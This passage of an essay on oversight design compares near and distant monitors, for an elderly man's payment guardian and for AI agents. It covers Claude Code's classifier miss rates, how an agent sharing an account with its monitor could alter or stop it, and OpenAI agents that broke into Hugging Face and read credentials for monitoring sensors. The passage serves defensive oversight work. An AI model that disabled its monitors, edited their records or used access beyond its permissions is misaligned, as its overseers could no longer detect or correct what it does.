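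The rules let the ombudsman report without consent if a resident can't communicate a decision and either has no representative or has one who seems to be acting against the resident's interests. A similar rule would suit the old man's guardian, provided that a person judges his capacity. If he sends £500 to a donkey sanctuary, his payment record won't show whether he did so because he was confused or because he likes donkeys.

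### When the named contact is the thief

The old man could agree to rules like these when he sets up the guardian, while nobody is rushing him:

| What the guardian sees | What it does | Who hears |
|---|---|---|
| He seems to have paid the gardener twice | Asks him | Only him |
| A large first payment to a stranger | Holds it for a day and tells him why | Him, then his daughter |
| Unusual payments that benefit his daughter | Asks him privately | Him, then a friend he has named as second contact |
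| Strangers' money passing through his account | Stops the next transfer | Him and the provider's fraud staff, who may go to the bank or the police |

The third row matters because the person he trusts most is also well placed to steal from him. If his daughter is the thief and the guardian reports every worry to her, she will learn which thefts it has noticed. She could also use the alerts to find out when he is paying a lawyer.

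American brokers already have a rule for this situation. FINRA, their regulator, has them ask each customer for a trusted contact, and lets them temporarily hold a withdrawal when they reasonably believe someone is exploiting an older customer. They normally have to tell the contact about the hold, but not if they reasonably believe the contact is responsible for the exploitation.

The simplest version is for the guardian to check whether a payment goes to one of his contacts. This would miss a daughter who uses a friend's account or takes his card to a cash machine, and it would flag one who buys his groceries and is paid back on Fridays. The guardian should therefore ask him about the payments before it suspects her, and ask where she can't see the question. If she set up his phone and knows the passcode, she could read a message on the screen, so someone from the provider should speak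 to him alone.

Changing the contact is harder to get right. A fraudster might tell him to remove his daughter from the list so that she won't hear about the next payment, and then the guardian ought to alert her. But he might be removing her because he has realised that she is stealing, and an alert would give her time to empty the account or put pressure on him. The guardian can't tell from the request which is happening. A second contact who doesn't depend on the first, such as an old friend or his solicitor, makes the problem more manageable, because the guardian can notify that person of any change and hold large payments until they have spoken to him.

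## Combining a near overseer with a distant one, and testing the result

The rules the old man and his guardian agree on protect him only if the guardian keeps applying them when somebody wants it to stop. A fraudster might phone him and persuade him to install a program that lets the fraudster control his phone. If the guardian is an app on that phone, the fraudster can dismiss its warnings and perhaps delete it. If it runs at his bank, the fraudster can't reach it, but it can't detect that a stranger is tapping the screen.

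People who build monitors for AI agents have the same problem. They can put the monitor inside the application, where it sees a lot, or leave the decision to a separate system the agent can't control. They can also collect records close to the agent and have a separate system judge those records.

### A monitor inside the application

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user by default before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Since August, new sessions on several paid plans have instead used a classifier, a model that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of arrangement an oversight layer, which needs a monitor to detect when someone should step in and a way for them to do so. Claude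 Code brings the user back in after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the classifier. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, skipped it. For the rest, a quick filter blocked anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasoned about whatever the filter had blocked. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true figure with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

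In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that the action was dangerous but wrongly treated it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A monitor in this position at least has the user's own words, which a more distant monitor might lack.

### When the monitor runs on the agent's authority

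A program can do whatever its account on the computer permits, so if the monitor runs under the same account as the agent, the agent may be able to change the monitor's settings, alter the records it reads or stop it altogether. An agent might do this without being hostile, either to remove an obstacle to finishing a task or because it followed instructions that somebody had hidden in a web page. If the monitor then raised no alerts, nobody could tell whether all had gone well or the monitor had stopped working. A check is independent only if the agent can't pass it without behaving acceptably.

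The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that this is a practical concern. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also got into the company's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI could no longer assume that the tool was out of the agents' reach, although reading credentials isn't the same as disabling the tool.

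Checking every action doesn't settle how close an overseer should be, either. Microsoft's (2026) toolkit has a policy engine that intercepts each of an agent's actions before it runs, usually in under a tenth of a millisecond. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, point out that the engine and the agent run in the same process, and that Microsoft describes the toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". (The kernel is the core of an operating system, which programs must go through to reach files or the network.) They propose a separate layer that all of an agent's inputs, memories and actions would have to pass through. They are promoting a rival design, and they support it with analysis rather than a measurement of how many failures it catches.

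*DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a monitor with its own authority. The agent can only propose actions, and the monitor checks each proposal against a list of permissions, allows or refuses it, and records the decision. An agent that hands work to another agent can't pass on wider permissions than it holds, and when the monitor withdraws a permission, it also withdraws every permission derived from it.

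### What the separate system doesn't know

Critics usually reply that a separate system lacks context. Zou and colleagues concede that low-level checks by the operating system have this weakness. If an attacker has planted false information in an agent's memory and the agent copies it into a file, the operating system can detect only that a permitted program is writing to a permitted file. Microsoft similarly complains that general-purpose policy engines have no built-in model of how an agent works, when to check it or what information to collect.

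Computer security specialists have argued for decades about how close a monitor should be to what it watches. In 2003, Garfinkel and Rosenblum compared programs that look for intruders from inside a computer with those that watch its network traffic, in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*. The inside program can see almost everything, but an intruder who takes over the computer can blind it or make it send false reports. The network program is much harder to attack but must infer from the traffic what is happening inside the computer.

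They built a prototype that ran the watched computer as a virtual machine, a simulated computer controlled by a layer of software beneath it. From that layer, their monitor could read the machine's memory and storage directly, while the machine could not access the monitor. If the monitor crashed, the layer could suspend the machine until the monitor restarted, whereas a crash in the other two designs usually leaves the computer running unwatched. The prototype detected real attacks, but it had to interpret the machine's raw memory, and an intruder could mislead it by rearranging that memory.

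For AI agents, the source of the context matters a good deal. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This keeps the agent from swaying the classifier toward a bad decision, and Anthropic found that adding the missing text made the classifier worse at catching overstepping. But leaving the text out also removes useful information. If the agent cancels a specific job that the user never named, for instance, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

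OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), on the other hand, reports that reading a model's reasoning can work far better than watching only its actions and outputs. The two companies tested different things, so both could be right. Anthropic considers the approaches complementary, because an agent may hide its reasons for a harmful action or reveal a bad intention before doing anything that looks harmful. A designer could use one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that doesn't, so that a persuasive explanation can mislead only one of them.

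A monitor can also get context from sources other than the agent. Anthropic strengthened its classifier mainly by giving it more facts about the agent's environment, such as whether the agent was sending code to a public destination. A monitor can also check a purchase against the shop's receipt and the bank balance. A second model that reads the same misleading web page as the agent adds much less, which is why *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* doesn't count such a critic as an external verifier. The critic may also be lenient if it is closely related to the agent's model.

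### Collecting nearby and judging at a distance

The remaining design splits the work between a component close to the agent, which gathers the evidence, and one out of the agent's reach, which decides what the evidence means. In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026), several outside tools can supply evidence about an agent's action, but only one authority can approve it. According to the paper, enforcement in the working version is only partial in places.

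The distant judge then depends on the collector. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer infrastructure, treats the collector as untrusted and checks its evidence for a digital signature. A signature proves who sent a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record was true. The paper accepts that a compromised but authorised source could still get false evidence through. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) has a related limit, because it relies on other systems to produce security warnings. It bases decisions on trusted rules rather than on anything the agent writes, and it can cut an agent's permissions after a warning.

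### A model of two overseers

How much a second overseer adds depends on numbers that few organisations have, but invented ones can show which of them matter. The detection rate is the product of two chances:

detection rate = chance of seeing × chance of reporting what it sees

Suppose a near overseer sees 80% of failures but reports only 60% of those, perhaps because it has come to regard many of them as normal. It then reports 48% of all failures (0.8 × 0.6). A distant overseer sees 40% of failures and reports 95% of those, or 38% of all failures (0.4 × 0.95). The near overseer would do worse only if it reported less than 47.5% of the failures it sees (0.38 / 0.8).

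If the organisation uses both overseers, a failure goes undetected only when both miss it. Suppose their misses are independent, so that the second overseer is no more likely to miss a failure the first has missed than any other. Together they then miss 0.52 × 0.62 = 0.32 of the failures and detect the other 0.68.

Their misses probably won't be independent, though. Suppose a fifth of all failures are invisible to both overseers, while their separate detection rates stay at 0.48 and 0.38. All their detections then come from the other four-fifths, so the near overseer catches 60% of the visible failures (0.48 / 0.8) and the distant one catches 47.5% (0.38 / 0.8). If their misses are otherwise independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.525 = 0.21 of the visible failures and catch 0.79, which is 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.63 of all failures.

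The organisation could instead have the near overseer pass on everything it sees and let the distant one judge it. This combines the near overseer's better observation with the distant one's better reporting, for a rate of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. But if only 70% of the relevant records reach the distant overseer, the rate falls to 0.53.

| Arrangement | Share of failures detected |
|---|---|
| Distant overseer alone | 0.38 |
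| Near overseer alone | 0.48 |
| Near collection, distant judgement, 70% of records passed on | 0.53 |
| Both, with a fifth of failures invisible to both | 0.63 |
| Both, with independent misses | 0.68 |
| Near collection, distant judgement, all records passed on | 0.76 |

Splitting the work therefore beats two separate overseers only if most records get through. The break-even point is 89% if the overseers' misses would have been independent, and 83% if they would have shared the blind spot. The missing records are also unlikely to be random, because anyone who withholds records will start with the embarrassing ones. And some of what a near overseer notices, such as a bank examiner's sense that the lending staff have become careless, is never recorded.

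The model leaves out false alarms. If the near overseer wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions and the distant one 1%, and their errors are independent, together they will wrongly flag about 300 of every 10,000 harmless actions. Someone has to review those flags, and Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore flags that come too often. More alarms could lower the chance of reporting, which the model treats as fixed. Each overseer might also take less care because the other is there.

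The model also leaves out cost and timing, and it treats all failures as equally serious, whether a misspelled invoice or an emptied bank account. A distant overseer that catches fewer failures but catches the ruinous ones could easily be the better choice. The model also ignores failures that an overseer prevents by watching or giving advice. The American banks may have lost some of that prevention when their supervisors moved away.

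### Planting failures

An organisation can estimate its overseer's detection rate by planting failures and counting how many the overseer reports. If it reports 30 out of 50, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46–72%. (A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests.) The overseer could therefore be missing more than half of failures or catching nearly three-quarters. If it reported 120 out of 200, the interval would narrow to 53–67%.

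Anthropic ran a large test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each tester's coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the gap may be smaller in real use because people working on their own projects have more to lose.

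The test also shows that a second overseer can add very little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier had allowed. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Together, the testers and the classifier caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Planted failures may be easier to catch than real ones. The earlier version of the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data and 17% of the 52 real cases of overstepping. These were different kinds of failure, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but I would trust a planted test more if its cases came from real incidents.

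The planted cases also have to stay secret. Apollo Research inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the classifier. Apollo then retested it with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and secret attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If Apollo had reused only the attacks it had shared, nobody could have told whether the classifier had improved in general or had just learned those examples.

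A planted failure is a better test of whether a human overseer notices problems than of whether they report them, because there is usually no colleague to protect. An organisation worried that loyalty might stop an overseer from reporting a problem could plant a failure in the work of someone the overseer knows, with that person's agreement. It should also compare the overseer's working notes with the final report. If the failure is in the notes but not the report, the overseer noticed it and didn't report it, so more access won't help.

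### Comparing what two overseers find

Some failures are too dangerous or too complicated to plant. An organisation can instead have two overseers examine the same work separately, then compare their lists of failures to estimate the total number. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one overseer finds 60 failures, the other finds 40, and 24 are on both lists. The second overseer found 24 of the first one's 60, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all failures, its own 40 imply a total of 100:

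60 × 40 / 24 = 100

Between them they found 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different failures, so they missed about 24.

Software teams have used such estimates to decide whether to keep inspecting a document, according to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014). It sets a minimum of four inspectors for a suitable estimate, so a result from two is rough. The organisation also has to record who found each failure, because merging the lists too early would lose the counts that the method needs. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists these counts, which in this example are 36 failures found only by the first overseer, 16 only by the second and 24 by both. The organisation should also remove false alarms before counting and keep the overseers from talking until both have finished, because a tip from one to the other would make the overlap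 look larger.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the same work contained another 25 failures that neither overseer could have seen. Neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 100. But the true total would be 125, and the overseers would have missed 49 failures instead of 24.

The lists also seem nearly complete when some failures are merely harder to find than others, because both overseers find the easy ones and their lists overlap heavily. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for differences in how hard the faults are to find and how skilled the testers are. These versions can correct for difficult failures, but no calculation based on the two lists can reveal a kind of failure that never appears on either.

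Anthropic's figures show how large the error can be, because the true number of dangerous commands was known. The testers caught 143 and the classifier caught 937, including 137 that the testers also caught. The overlap method would give an estimate of 143 × 937 / 137 = 978 dangerous commands, which implies that the pair missed 35. The true number was 1,053, so the pair missed 110.

The estimate can also be too high. If a near overseer mostly finds bullying and a distant one mostly finds accounting errors, their lists will barely overlap, even if each finds nearly every failure of that type. The method works best when applied to one type of failure at a time, and only to types that both overseers had a fair chance of finding.

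### Signs that the arrangement is failing

Between tests, the organisation has to rely on signs of trouble, and OpenAI had several before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reports that on 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. About a month earlier, another team had seen an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI later accepted that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response.

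Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of agents' reasoning and tool use. That should help it see more, but its staff had already seen the warning in June. OpenAI also needed a rule, written beforehand, about what would stop an evaluation, and someone to connect the June alert with the earlier sightings.

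Other signs point to other changes:

| Sign | Likely trouble | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer approves nearly everything | Nobody is reading closely, or the work really is fine | Plant failures to find out which |
| Planted failures get through late in a session | Fatigue | Shorter sessions, with fewer and more important decisions |
| A regular overseer reports much less than a newcomer | Familiarity, or capture | Add an inspector who doesn't know the place |
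| Outsiders discover failures first | The overseer can't see that kind of failure | Extend its access to the earliest sign |
| Alerts arrive and nothing happens | No agreed threshold, or no authority to act | Decide in advance what stops the work and who stops it |
| Records have gaps, or sit just inside the limit | Someone is losing or editing them | Back-checks, and a second route for the records |
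| People switch the monitor off | Too many interruptions | Fewer checks on harmless actions, and firm blocks on the worst ones |
| The monitor and the agent make the same mistakes | They share a model or a source of information | A different model, and evidence that the agent didn't write |

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself that people weren't reading, because most of the commands in Claude Code are probably safe and a perfect reviewer would also approve most of them. The planted commands are much better evidence. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. The difference may partly reflect disagreements about how to do the work, but it suggests that people give more thought to a plan than to a command late in a long series.

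Switching the monitor off is less ambiguous. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. An organisation that counted only what its reviewers caught would miss those sessions.

### Testing the old man's guardian

One family sees too few frauds to measure how well a guardian works. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and the old man makes 40 payments a month, he will face a fraud about once every two years. The provider therefore has to run the tests across all its customers, and should tell families how many frauds it planted, what kinds they were and how many the guardian caught.

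Splitting the guardian in two makes sense when a scam caller takes control of the old man's phone. An app on the phone could detect that he is on a call or that someone else is controlling the screen, and send only that fact to a system at the bank, which would decide whether to hold the payment. Deleting the app wouldn't let the caller release the money. The bank would also have to hold large payments to strangers when the app stops reporting, or deleting the app would be the easiest way to avoid the check. This will occasionally delay a legitimate payment, such as one to the old man's roofer, because his phone has run out of battery.

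The provider can test the software by inserting invented frauds into copies of real payment records, where no money moves and nobody gets upset. This doesn't test the people, so if the old man and his daughter agree, the provider could also send her a test alert a couple of times a year, without saying when, and see how long she takes to ring him. It shouldn't stage a frightening telephone call to see what he does.

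The provider could compare the guardian's list of confirmed frauds with the one kept by the bank's own fraud team. But both work mainly from payments, so both may miss a man who sends £300 a month to a fiancée he has never met. An estimate of total fraud based on the overlap between the lists will be too low by the number of customers like him. To learn about them, the provider needs to count the frauds that customers and relatives report later.

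The family can watch for a few signs themselves. If the old man taps "it's fine" on every warning, the guardian should send fewer of them, and a person should ring him about the large payments. If the alert reaches his daughter after the money has gone, the one-day hold needs to cover more kinds of payment. If she keeps hearing about suspicious callers from his neighbour and never from the guardian, the guardian isn't getting the information it needs, and he may have to decide whether to give it more access to his calls. If he has started going to the cash machine twice a week, someone should ask him whether a caller told him to or he is just tired of being watched. In the second case, the guardian should probably tell his daughter less.
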